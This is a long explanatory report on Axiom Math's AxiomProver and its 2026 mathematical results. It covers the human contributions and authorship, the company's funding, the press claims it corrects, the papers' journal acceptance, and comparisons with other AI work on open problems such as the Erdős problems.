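| Chen–Gendron conjecture | The conjecture and, later, one identity as a separate task | The link to Jacobi symbols, the identity and its formal proof | A shorter formula for the spin parity |

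The first three results fit the definition well, because each came from a single run with one set of inputs. The Chen–Gendron work is harder to classify. The identity $N_k(n)=F_k(n+1)-F_k(n)$ came from AxiomProver's answer in the first phase, but people chose it as the part to formalize and wrote the task file for the second phase.

In their July version, Chen and colleagues say that the system ran "fully autonomously", a phrase they define for the run that produced the Lean files. For the first phase, they don't say how many answers AxiomProver gave or how much of the written argument came from it. Lean did not check the link to Jacobi symbols, so a person had to recognize that the link was correct.

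For all four results, the only evidence that the system worked autonomously is the authors' word. A Lean file can show that a proof is valid, but not whether a person helped write it.

Later projects often gave the system more to start from. The input for Axiom Math's *On the paucity of lattice triangles*, from March, included Ono's draft of the proof, which contained "some correctable mistakes". In April, AxiomProver formalized the first theorem of *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026) before the mathematicians had settled the content of the other two.

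### From a Lean file to a paper

People wrote the papers after AxiomProver had finished, and they say they did so without using AI. They also wrote the small programs that accompany two of the papers and test or generate examples.

Writing such a paper takes mathematical work because a Lean file does not distinguish the important steps from the routine ones. The kernel checks only that each step is valid. The length of a step does not show its importance either. In its post about the Putnam exam, Axiom (2026) mentions a simple fact about positivity that took more than 60 lines of Lean.

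The mathematicians have to find the few key steps in the argument. In the file on partially regular primes, they also had to recognize that citing the von Staudt–Clausen theorem could replace a long stretch of the proof. In the paper on Fel's conjecture, Chen and colleagues sum up the strategy as replacing $z$ with $e^t$ whenever possible. Lean can check the resulting calculations without anyone stating that idea.

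Chen and colleagues write that this kind of paper "is not a matter of reformatting". They could also choose a different route. Their written proof about partially regular primes uses the prime number theorem, which AxiomProver did not need in the experiment that found the constant 10, so the two proofs differ in content as well as style.

This makes the papers a poor guide to how the system reasons. If a published proof is short, elegant or clumsy, that may be due to the people who rewrote it. To judge AxiomProver's own mathematics, one has to read the proof files. The Chen–Gendron paper is probably a better guide than the others, because its authors say the system supplied the strategy of the written proof.

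In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Ono estimated that finding the solution takes 90% of a mathematician's mental effort but fills perhaps a third of the paper, while the rest explains what others already know. He hoped that AI would take over much of the routine work. In the February projects, AxiomProver found the proofs and people wrote the background, which is almost the reverse of the division he hoped for.

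### Checking the literature

People also had to find out whether the results were new. For the two published conjectures, they could ask the people who had posed them. Dawei Chen was a coauthor, and the paper on Fel's conjecture thanks Fel for discussions. Ken Ribet, of the Herbrand–Ribet theorem, commented on a draft of the paper about partially regular primes.

The paper on dead ends also had knowledgeable readers. Chen and colleagues thank Steven J. Miller, whose group had raised the question, and Scott Kominers, who had studied digit walks along the Fibonacci numbers. But the authors did not know of Mirsky's work until Soundararajan told them about it, after they had posted the paper. They will not submit the paper to a journal.

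The oversight was a human one, although Ono told Physics Today that AI can help him avoid missing a reference.

### Authorship and credit

The papers on Fel's conjecture, partially regular primes and dead ends each list 21 authors in alphabetical order, with symbols for their roles. Each paper has five mathematical contributors, sixteen engineering contributors and two principal investigators, Letong (Carina) Hong and Shubho Sengupta. These add up to 23 because Kenny Lau and Jujian Zhang are both mathematical and engineering contributors. The symbols do not show who chose a problem, interpreted the Lean code or wrote the text.

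The Chen–Gendron paper lists Dawei Chen and four of Axiom's mathematicians as authors and thanks the engineering team in the acknowledgments. Most of the engineers are listed as authors on the other three papers because they built AxiomProver, which the Chen–Gendron paper also depended on.

None of the papers lists AxiomProver as an author. Their abstracts credit it with the proofs, and a separate section or appendix describes what it did. Almost everyone who wrote these descriptions works for the company developing the system. Dawei Chen is the only author with an address outside the company.

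The contributors to Mathlib get only a citation, although all the formal proofs rely on their library. Axiom Math acknowledged this reliance after the run on Fel's conjecture, when it said that the library's quality and breadth usually limit what such a system can do.

Axiom has since tried other arrangements. Kenny Lau alone signed the appendix about AxiomProver in *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv*. Andrew Granville is the sole author of *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields*, from November, and he describes the system's part in his introduction. AxiomProver translated his proof of one theorem into Lean and improved some of his inequalities, which limit the degrees of polynomials that add up to zero. It found the sharper version for four polynomials, and Granville's final paper covers any number. His account separates the contributions more clearly than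 the February papers do, because he had a complete draft before the system began.

### How many problems did AxiomProver fail to solve?

The February papers report four successes but not how many problems Axiom tried. Axiom would have needed to try about seven problems to get four successes if AxiomProver solved 60% of them, and about forty if it solved 10%.

The paper on partition polynomials, from May, does report failures. A partition of a number is a way to write it as a sum, so the partitions of 2 are 2 and 1 + 1. Cristina Ballantine, George Beck, Brooke Feigon and Kathrin Maurischat had assigned a fraction to each partition and studied the sum of these fractions. For the number 2 it is

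$$\frac1{1+x^2}+\frac1{(1+x)^2}=\frac{2(1+x+x^2)}{(1+x^2)(1+x)^2}.$$

They made ten conjectures about the numerators and denominators of such sums, for all partitions and for special kinds. Chen and colleagues gave AxiomProver each conjecture as a separate task, and it proved six:

| Subject | Conjectures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Common factors and divisibility | 3 | All proved |
| Special values and recurrences | 3 | All proved, one after people corrected the printed formula |
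| Patterns in the sizes of the coefficients | 3 | One disproved as printed, two unresolved |
| Whether the numerator can be factored | 1 | Unresolved |

The disproof concerns a list of coefficients conjectured to be log-concave, meaning that the square of each entry is at least the product of its two neighbours. AxiomProver found that this fails for the number 4, where the list is 4, 10, 18, 18, 20, 18, 18, 10, 4. The second 18 has a square of 324, but its neighbours, 18 and 20, multiply to 360. The four mathematicians replied that they had meant to exclude 4 and 5, and the corrected conjecture is still open.

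Six out of ten is evidence that the system often fails even on problems that Axiom considers suitable. But it is not an estimate of the success rate in February, because the system may have changed in the three months between the papers and the problems were of a different kind. Fel's conjecture and the Chen–Gendron conjecture had been open for years, while the paper with the ten conjectures appeared on 11 May, eight days before the date on Axiom's reply, so other mathematicians had hardly had time to try them.

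The ten tasks were also closely related. Two of the conjectures that AxiomProver proved are equivalent, as the people who posed them had already noted, so the six successes amount to five separate results. The written proofs for common factors build on lemmas from the original paper. Their main new step, which settles three of the six conjectures, shows that at certain complex numbers all the remaining terms point in the same direction and so cannot cancel.

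Even with ten unrelated problems, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 85%. Axiom also chose which paper's conjectures to attempt, and might not have published anything if AxiomProver had solved none of them.

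## Who is Axiom Math?

Axiom Math is the business name of Axiom Quant Inc., which Carina Hong started while a student at Stanford University. VnExpress' *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono* dates the founding to March 2025, and one investor says work began in July. The company was therefore less than a year old when it posted the four February papers.

### Founders and funding

Hong is from Guangzhou, China. She studied mathematics and physics at MIT, where she won the Morgan Prize for undergraduate research, and then earned a master's degree in neuroscience at Oxford. She enrolled in law and mathematics degrees at Stanford but left during her first year.

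She met Shubho Sengupta, an AI researcher at Meta, in a coffee shop near the university, where they spent hours discussing a model that would specialize in mathematics. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) names both as founders, though later accounts often call only Hong the founder. Sengupta is the chief technology officer. He had spent eight years at Meta after writing software libraries for Nvidia's graphics chips.

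The Information reported in 2025 that Hong had no product yet but was seeking $50 million at a valuation of $300 million to $500 million. In October 2025 the company announced that it had raised $64 million at a valuation of $300 million. The venture capital firm B Capital led the round, and Greycroft, Madrona and Menlo Ventures also took part.

Menlo Ventures announced the next funding round five months later, on 12 March 2026, in *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works*. The firm was leading a $200 million investment at a valuation of $1.6 billion, including the new money, so the investors valued the existing business at about $1.4 billion. The company had just over 30 employees.

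### Ken Ono's move from Virginia

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that Hong hired Ken Ono in December 2025 as the company's fifteenth employee, after the first funding round. His title is "founding mathematician". Some accounts call him a cofounder, but he joined too late to be one. He had mentored Hong when she was an undergraduate.

Ono told Physics Today that he had been very skeptical about using AI for mathematical research. That changed in May 2025 at a meeting in Berkeley, where mathematicians were writing hard problems to test AI models. He found that OpenAI's o4-mini could get an answer wrong but still identified the right papers in his field, including his own. He spent June and July depressed about his future and later considered several offers from Silicon Valley.

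Menlo Ventures says that Ono "resigned a tenured professorship" at the University of Virginia, but Ono announced that he was taking leave and wrote, "This isn't a goodbye to UVA". He continues to supervise his students there remotely, according to SwimSwam's *Renowned Professor Ken Ono Taking Leave From Virginia* (SwimSwam covers competitive swimming, and Ono advises athletes in the sport).

At Axiom, Ono explains to the engineers how mathematicians work, but doesn't write code. In one week in April he wrote three internal papers for them. His salary is similar to what he earned at Virginia, but he also owns shares. Physics Today first reported him as saying he had no equity, then corrected the article on 1 May after he clarified. His shares matter because he is a coauthor of the February papers and often explains their importance to reporters.

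### Other mathematicians and researchers

François Charton came from Meta. In 2019 he showed that a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, could learn to solve integrals symbolically. He later worked on a model that finds Lyapunov functions, which mathematicians use to prove that a physical system is stable. The model finds these functions for many systems, but it does not provide the general method that mathematicians have lacked since the 1890s, though Menlo Ventures describes the work as solving "a 130-year-old math problem".

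Charton's research is mostly about finding examples and patterns, whereas AxiomProver looks for proofs. In March 2026, Axiom released a separate tool, Axplorer, to help people who study mathematical datasets find such examples and patterns.

Evan Chen coauthored all four February papers and is listed first on three, whose author lists are alphabetical. Before joining Axiom, he was best known for training students for mathematical olympiads and for his textbook on olympiad geometry.

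Kenny Lau began contributing to Mathlib as a student at Imperial College London, so he knows both the mathematics and the library the proofs depend on. This helps explain why the February papers list him as both a mathematical and an engineering contributor.

### Why investors pay for theorem proving

The business case rests on verified code, which means a program that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Since Lean is also a programming language, the program and the proof can go in the same file:

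```lean
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat := if a ≤ b then b else a
theorem larger_spec (a b : Nat) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b := by
  unfold larger; constructor <;> split <;> omega
```

The first line is a program that returns the larger of two numbers. The theorem states that the result is never smaller than either of them. A programmer could test this on a few thousand pairs, but the proof covers every pair.

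More useful specifications might require that a payment system never loses money during a transfer, or that a program never writes outside its own memory. Proving that programs meet such specifications has been too expensive for most software. Menlo Ventures estimates that verification traditionally took 20 lines of proof for every line of code, and people with PhD-level training. The customers were organizations such as NASA and Amazon's cloud business, and the market was worth a few billion dollars at most.

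Menlo is betting that AI will make it cheap to prove code correct, just as it makes unverified code abundant. Language models now write a lot of software that usually works, but a company that relies on it may not know when it fails. If a system like AxiomProver could check that code automatically, almost any business that ships software could be a customer. Axiom can develop the system on research mathematics because the problems are hard and Lean can check the answers.

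However, Menlo goes too far when it writes that this kind of AI "cannot hallucinate". For example, a program that returned $a+b$ would also satisfy the specification above, since the sum is never smaller than either number. To rule this out, the specification must also require the result to equal $a$ or $b$. Real software has far longer specifications, and someone has to notice what is missing. Formal statements in mathematics have the same weakness, but a business often has no precise statement to start from.

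It was also unclear in March how well AxiomProver's abilities would carry over to software. Menlo reported "early but striking signs" that they did, even though the model had no training on code. It gave no figures. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026), thought that Axiom had chosen the right approach and that the challenge was to scale it up.

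In her interview with Thought Economics, Hong listed financial trading, chip design and cryptographic protocols as other possible markets. *Axiom Math*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, says that Axiom had no revenue in early 2026 and that investors hoped it would sell to quantitative finance firms. No later revenue figure seems to be public. Axiom raised the March round partly to bring its first products to market.

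Axiom's rival Harmonic has attracted similar investment, raising $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026). Harmonic makes much the same argument about a market for answers that a computer can verify. The similar valuations suggest that investors are paying for the field's prospects as much as for anything particular to Axiom.

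### The value of publicity

Axiom had no revenue to report, so its theorems were its main evidence of progress. Sacra dates the second funding round to February 2026, the same month as the four papers. Menlo used Axiom's mathematical results to justify the investment, though there is no sign that the company timed the papers to help it raise money.

SiliconANGLE cited the perfect score on the 2025 Putnam exam but did not mention that some of the solutions came after time ran out. It also said that the system had proved a "20-year-old" conjecture that Ono had tried repeatedly over the years to solve, without success. Its description matches the Chen–Gendron conjecture, but that conjecture was about five years old, and Dawei Chen told Ono about it only in January 2026.

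In May the company gave Axios an exclusive story about journals accepting its papers. Ono told Axios that, to his knowledge, Axiom was the first to bring such pairs of written papers and AI-produced formal proofs into journals "in this explicit way". Such reports are useful for learning what Axiom achieved, but the judgments of importance in them often come from people who own part of the company.

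### The second half of 2026

Axiom reported a perfect score on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. By then, this was no longer unusual for an AI system. 24 Канал's *Математичний тріумф машин* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from 23 July, credits models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu with the first perfect AI scores. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google had each solved five of the six problems.

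The company also published research papers more frequently. One concerns the Collatz conjecture, that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. Lech Mazur had proved that a positive share of starting numbers reach 1 quickly, and AxiomProver's task was to formalize and improve his work. It found a refinement that gives an explicit lower limit for this share, and Lau then published the refinement. The limit is tiny, and the conjecture remains open.

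Axiom Math's *Selected publications* notes that the Lean proofs of three later results from September, including one on card shuffling, assume theorems from the literature.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom's largest project of the year was a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that mathematicians had already proved. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem lists all of them: the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups on at least five symbols, sixteen families called groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions.

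The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to formalize the proof in Lean. The agents wrote about 43.1 million lines, or 1.8 million a day. Because people directed the work, the run was not autonomous in the sense of the February papers. Самойлова's *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики* (2026) adds that group theorists who knew the original proof also took part.

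The work exposed 34 significant problems in the published arguments. The most serious affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which uses the structure of a subgroup to determine the family of the whole simple group. Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to an assertion in one published proof. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is still true, and other proofs of it remain valid. Axiom's mathematicians built a different argument on Ronald Solomon's 1976 work.

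Nobody will read 43 million lines, so a reader has to rely on the kernel and check the main statement. Checking the statement is harder here than for the February results because it has to define every group on the list. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Lean blog post, warns that one should run certain tests on AI-written Lean code before treating it as evidence for a theorem.

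Size also brings a risk of waste, because a formal proof can be correct and still be hard for others to build on. On 16 October, eleven days before Axiom released the code, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, objected to calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They feared that careless work would do lasting damage, though they did not name Axiom.

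Axiom says it designed its next release for reuse. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (Axiom Math, 4 November 2026) announced a Lean version, about 16 million lines long, of a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. In February the company had avoided such work where it could, but by November it was building libraries large enough to let it attempt problems in many more fields.

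### The extended Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the function

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{4^s}+\cdots,$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers $s$ where the sum itself makes no sense. The hypothesis is that every zero with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly $1/2$. This limits how unevenly the primes can be spread.

A number field $K$ is a number system made by adding a root of a polynomial to the fractions. Each has its own version of this function, the Dedekind zeta function $\zeta_K(s)$, and the extended Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about all of them. In October, Axiom's mathematicians proved the weaker result that no $\zeta_K(s)$ has a zero with real part greater than $31/32$. The next day, Manjul Bhargava used it to make progress on Emil Artin's famous conjecture about the remainders that powers of a number leave when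 divided by primes.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the original Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, in which the numerators follow certain repeating patterns. Nine days later, Axiom extended the method in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026).

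A field is totally real if it comes from a polynomial whose roots are all real. The result already followed from Alpöge's work for some of these fields. For example, the zeta function for the field of $x^2-2$ is the product of $\zeta(s)$ and a Dirichlet L-function. The roots of $x^3-4x+1$ are also all real, but the zeta function for its field does not split into such factors, so the result is new for that field. The paper also covers CM fields, which are formed by adding the square root of a suitable negative number to a totally real field. Cook (2026) points out in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* that the paper does not cover every number field. The field of $x^3-2$, which has one real root and two complex ones, is neither totally real nor CM.

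The proof finds an upper and a lower bound for the same quantity and compares them. It relies on three published results that Axiom did not prove again. The averaged Colmez formula gives the main term in the comparison, and two theorems about the Brumer–Stark conjecture limit the error. Lean checked only that the new theorems follow from these three results.

According to 凤凰网's *Axiom宣布证明扩展黎曼假设，并找到广义拉马努金-彼得松猜想新证明路径* (2026), a Chinese news report from 30 November, the Lean code introduces the three results as axioms. Axiom promised a version that does not assume them, and nobody in the Lean community had yet verified the code independently. Alpöge's proof needs no such assumptions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran its roughly 17 million lines through two kernels and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

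The November paper lists only Axiom Math as its author. Hexagon, the site that hosts it, labels the text a mix of human and AI writing and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". People wrote the February papers themselves.

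## How did mathematicians, journals and the press respond?

On 7 February 2026, users of the Lean forum spent about ten hours discussing whether Axiom's news mattered. Nguyễn had asked if the problem was "really a big deal" and if its proof was special. Most replies were about Fel's conjecture, which Axiom had announced on X.

Thomas Browning thought the announcement was "slightly overhyped". He pointed out that Fel had stated the conjecture in a recent paper that almost nobody else had cited. Google Scholar listed six citations, five from papers Fel wrote alone and one from Axiom. Browning found it interesting that AI was starting to tackle published conjectures, but thought it a stretch to call this one a big deal.

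His list leaves out the 2025 paper by Tewodros Amdeberhan, Fel and Ken Ono, which also presents the conjecture as an open problem. That hardly weakens his point, because two of its three authors are Fel himself and Ono, who later joined Axiom. Nobody outside this group seems to have worked on the conjecture.

### Was the conjecture hard, and was it important?

Timothy Chow replied that it is usually very difficult to judge how hard a problem is before many people have tried it. Some problems look easy and turn out to be hard. Others remain unsolved after many people have tried them, and people tend to call them easy once someone finds a short solution. Chow called this the "egg of Columbus effect", after the story in which Columbus stands an egg on its end by cracking the tip, and everyone then finds the trick obvious. He didn't accept that a short proof makes a problem easy. But he saw no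 sign that anyone except Fel had worked on this one, so he thought there was too little evidence to call it hard or easy.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said that however easy the mathematics was, a machine had solved the problem "with no human involvement" and people now knew something they had not known before. If anyone called the conjecture easy just because its proof was short, he would challenge them to prove it without looking at that proof.

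The first observation needs a qualification, since people chose the problem and wrote out its definitions. The challenge is also hard to run fairly because the abstract by Chen and colleagues mentions exponential generating functions, which gives readers much of the idea.

Browning's citation count mainly shows how few people had looked at the conjecture. It had been in print for years, but that is weak evidence of difficulty if hardly anyone tried to prove it. There is a little evidence that it was difficult. Fel knew the subject better than anyone and got stuck after seven cases, even with a computer algebra program. In 2025 he, Amdeberhan and Ono proved two of his other conjectures about the polynomials $T_n$ and left this one open, though they did not say how hard they had tried. The conjecture was probably harder than an exercise, but a specialist in generating functions might have proved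 it quickly.

The citation count is a better indicator of importance, because if other mathematicians had needed the formula, some would have cited the paper that proposed it. Chen and colleagues say they chose the problem partly because the $T_n$ had recently reappeared elsewhere in mathematics, but that reappearance was the subject of the paper by Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono.

However, specialized mathematics normally has few readers. Ono told Physics Today that he had wondered whether to write "20 more papers that only people in my field will read" or to work on AI. The Chen–Gendron conjecture is arguably the most important of the four results, because published formulas in geometry depended on it, but the forum hardly discussed it.

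### "Theory-building" mathematics

Bryan Wang asked what Axiom meant by "theory-building math", a phrase from its announcement. Chow thought the phrase came from a distinction the mathematician Timothy Gowers drew in an essay between problem solvers and theory builders. Axiom probably wanted to set Fel's conjecture apart from the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by Paul Erdős, some of which AI systems had already solved.

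Chow saw no sharp boundary between the two kinds of mathematics, and he did not think a conjecture's subject area could determine which kind its solution was. In his view, an AI system would clearly be building theory if it came up with a concept as revolutionary as Alexander Grothendieck's schemes, which changed the foundations of algebraic geometry.

Adam Topaz examined the Lean code and called it "very very very far" from theory building. He then realized that he had opened the files of a different paper. Those files needed only basic parts of Mathlib, such as congruences and finite sums, so they were almost certainly for the Chen–Gendron identity. The proof of Fel's conjecture was less elementary, since it used Mathlib's file on Bernoulli numbers. Topaz eventually called it "pretty impressive" for an AI, but he did not withdraw his objection to the theory-building label.

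Buzzard agreed with the objection and suggested that AxiomProver had solved a problem "so that Fel could build a theory". This description is fair, because Fel defined the quantities $K_p$ and the polynomials $T_n$ and found the formula that connects them, and the proof contains no new concept as important as these.

In Axiom's defence, Chow suggested that the proof might have required a fluent command of more concepts and earlier results than the Erdős problems did. He compared two ways of doing mathematics to MacGyver, the television character who improvises with whatever is at hand, and the Borg of *Star Trek*, who assimilate everything they meet. Axiom's claim sounded to him more like the Borg. The Borg comparison suits the Chen–Gendron conjecture better than Fel's, because there AxiomProver connected a count from geometry with nineteenth-century lemmas that the people working on it had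 not thought to use.

### What the headlines claimed

Two days after the forum discussion, the technology site eWeek ran an article by Harvey (2026), in *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack*. The headline has no basis, since only a handful of people are known to have studied the conjecture. The article correctly lists the files that AxiomProver received, but several other claims are wrong or go too far:

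- It presents the result as an AI discovering a new mathematical truth. Fel had discovered the formula, and AxiomProver proved it.
- It says the proof converts discrete patterns into "smoother continuous functions". In fact the proof treats each series as a list of coefficients, so it needs neither continuity nor convergence.
- It describes how the system first understood the problem, then translated it, then chose a strategy. Axiom published the input and output files, which do not show the order of the work.
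- It imagines AI that can guarantee that a medical device won't malfunction. A proof can show that the device's software meets a specification, but it cannot prevent a sensor from breaking.

WIRED's report is more useful because it includes an account from Dawei Chen. According to *A New AI Math Startup Just Cracked 4 Previously Unsolved Problems*, a digest that quotes the report, Chen told Ono about his conjecture and Ono presented him with a proof the next morning. "Everything fell into place naturally after that," Chen said. The paper gives no running time, so Chen's account is the best public evidence of how fast the system found the proof.

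But WIRED also wrote that AxiomProver devised a proof "which it helpfully verified itself". In fact people had to check everything except one identity.

The phrase "4 Previously Unsolved Problems" is also misleading, since only two of the four were published conjectures. A reporter could hardly have known about Leon Mirsky's work on dead ends, which Axiom's own mathematicians had missed. But it was clear from the paper on partially regular primes that nobody else had posed its question.

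The worst errors are in *AI startup Axiom cracks four unsolved mathematical problems* (2026), an article dated 5 February. Its table of achievements has four entries:

| Entry in the article | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron conjecture, with a "full formal proof" | Lean checked one identity, not the conjecture |
| Fel's conjecture, "Ramanujan connection found" | Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono had published the connection in 2025 |
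| Putnam 2025 competition | The examiners already knew the answers |
| "Unspecified Topology Problem" | None of the four papers is about topology |

The article says that details of the topology proof were "pending peer review", but Axiom's February papers contain no topology problem. The table omits the partial regularity theorem and the dead-end density result. The writer probably knew that there were four results but not what they were.

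The company's language may have contributed to the confusion about verification. Axiom Math (2026) wrote in its post of 5 February that it aimed for results that one can check "down to the last inference", and that a proof counts only once the checker accepts it. This describes the work on Fel's conjecture, the subject of the post, but not the work on the Chen–Gendron conjecture. The post also called the Fel project an "early test case", a much more modest description than the headlines gave.

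### Announcing before review

All of this coverage appeared before any journal is known to have accepted one of the papers. Later in the year, 16 mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematicians asked researchers to disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work properly and publish in peer-reviewed outlets. They also warned against announcing results before other mathematicians can evaluate them through formal channels.

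The declaration came after an OpenAI result in May, so Axiom could not have followed it in February. By the declaration's standards, Axiom did well on disclosure, since every abstract credits AxiomProver, but worse on earlier work, because of Mirsky. It also publicized the results before peer review.

But early release also had advantages. Anyone could run the Lean files without waiting for a referee. And Chen and colleagues received Kannan Soundararajan's correction about Mirsky because they had posted the paper publicly.

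### Which papers reached journals?

In May, Axiom told Axios that five leading journals had accepted papers with proofs from AxiomProver. It had more papers under review, eight on arXiv and six in preparation. The Axios article first calls the proofs "published" but later says only that the journals had accepted them, which happens before publication. It doesn't name the journals.

Backlist's *AxiomProver-generated math papers accepted by peer-reviewed journals*, a short news summary, lists the papers' fields as algebraic geometry, representation theory, number theory and combinatorics. It calls the journals "solid", whereas Axiom had called them "leading". Its headline wrongly credits AxiomProver with the papers, which people wrote.

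The public record for the four February papers is incomplete:

| Paper | Peer review | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Fel's conjecture | Revised version thanks the referees | *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, volume 224 (2026) |
| Chen–Gendron conjecture | July version thanks the referee | Not announced |
| Partial regularity theorem | No public information | Not announced |
| Dead-end density result | Authors will not submit it | None |

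At most three of the five accepted papers can therefore come from the February group, and the one in representation theory presumably does not. The Chen–Gendron paper would fit algebraic geometry or number theory, but a referee's report does not mean that a journal has accepted it. By December, Axiom Math's list of selected publications went back only to September and named no journals.

The journal had accepted Chen and colleagues' paper on Fel's conjecture by 25 June, less than five months after they posted the first version. Many mathematics papers wait longer than that for a first referee report. The journal had already published the paper on the $T_n$ by Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono, so its editors knew the subject.

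Acceptance there partly answers Browning's doubts about the theorem's importance. Editors and referees in combinatorics thought it worth publishing, which a formal proof could not establish. But his doubts remain reasonable, because journals publish many correct, new results that few people go on to use.

The journal listing names only the preprint's five mathematical contributors as authors: Evan Chen, Kenny Lau, Seewoo Lee, Ono and Jujian Zhang. It omits the other 16 authors, and there is no public explanation for the change.

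### What changed in review

Chen and colleagues thank the referees of the paper on Fel's conjecture "for helpful corrections" but do not list them. Some slips survived in the revised preprint, including the misprinted denominator in $K_3$. Another is in the passage that compares two definitions of $T_n$. There the authors give the coefficient of $t^n$ in

$$(e^{x_1t}-1)(e^{x_2t}-1)\cdots(e^{x_mt}-1)$$

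as $(-1)^{m+1}\,n!\,P_n$, where $P_n$ is Fel's alternating sum of $n$-th powers. They should have divided by $n!$ instead of multiplying. With a single variable $x$, for example, $P_n$ is $x^n$, and the coefficient of $t^n$ in $e^{xt}-1$ is $x^n/n!$.

Neither slip affects the theorem, and the journal may have corrected both before publication.

The July version of the Chen–Gendron paper adds details about the Lean files and the run, and it corrects a term. In February, Chen and colleagues had credited the system with a "Jacobi-sum reformulation", but a Jacobi sum is a different object in number theory, and the July version has "Jacobi-symbol". Chen and colleagues do not say which of these changes the referee requested.

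### Was pairing a paper with a formal proof new?

Ono told Axios that, as far as Axiom knew, it was the first to bring such pairs into journals, and he called the combination "an important new step for the field".

Mathematicians had been publishing papers alongside formal proofs for years. In 2017, Thomas Hales and his colleagues described their formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, in the journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi*. In 2025, Brasca and colleagues described their formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in a journal devoted to formalized mathematics. In both cases, people had directed the formalization, and the theorem already had an accepted proof.

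The papers also differ in purpose. Brasca and colleagues wrote about the formalization itself, including which parts belong in Mathlib for others to use. They had kept moving material there, and Mathlib now contains the case $n=3$ of Fermat's Last Theorem. In Axiom's two conjecture papers, the main text is an ordinary mathematical proof and the Lean work is in an appendix. The authors tell readers who care only about the mathematics that they can skip the appendix.

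Ono's claim is therefore wrong if it refers to any journal article with a formal proof. It is more plausible if it refers only to new theorems published in ordinary mathematics journals with formal proofs written by an AI system. The paper on Fel's conjecture fits that description. The Chen–Gendron paper would fit it only in part, because its formal proof covers just the identity.

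## How do these results compare with other AI solutions of open problems in early 2026?

Several AI systems solved research problems in early 2026, and most attracted more attention than AxiomProver. Mathematicians mainly followed First Proof and the steady stream of solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős. First Proof was a challenge whose ten questions came out on 5 February, the same day as Axiom's post about Fel's conjecture.

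### The Erdős problems

Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, sometimes offering a cash prize. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which listed 1,179 by February 2026. Some are central questions in number theory and combinatorics, and others are curiosities that hardly anyone had looked at since Erdős wrote them down. The site marks each problem as open or solved, but a few marked open already had published solutions that nobody had connected with Erdős.

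AI first proved useful for finding existing solutions to Erdős problems. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, then at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT about problem 339 and got a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found nine more in the same way. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by 12 February AI tools had helped mark about 100 problems as solved, mostly through literature searches. In many other cases a model had combined known theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two, it had produced an original proof with little human input.

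A study led by Google DeepMind gives an idea of how often AI succeeds on open problems. The team ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. *LeanMarathon* (2026) notes that of 200 candidate solutions the team graded, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". That is 13 solutions, which matches the total of four new and nine old ones.

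### Problem 728

The best-known January success came from two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. They had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. On Christmas morning they announced a solution to problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had already settled it in 1977.

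By 4 January they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to find an argument for problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Barreto then used Aristotle, a system built by Axiom's rival Harmonic, to produce a formal proof in Lean. This proof covers the whole theorem, unlike AxiomProver's formal proof for the Chen–Gendron conjecture.

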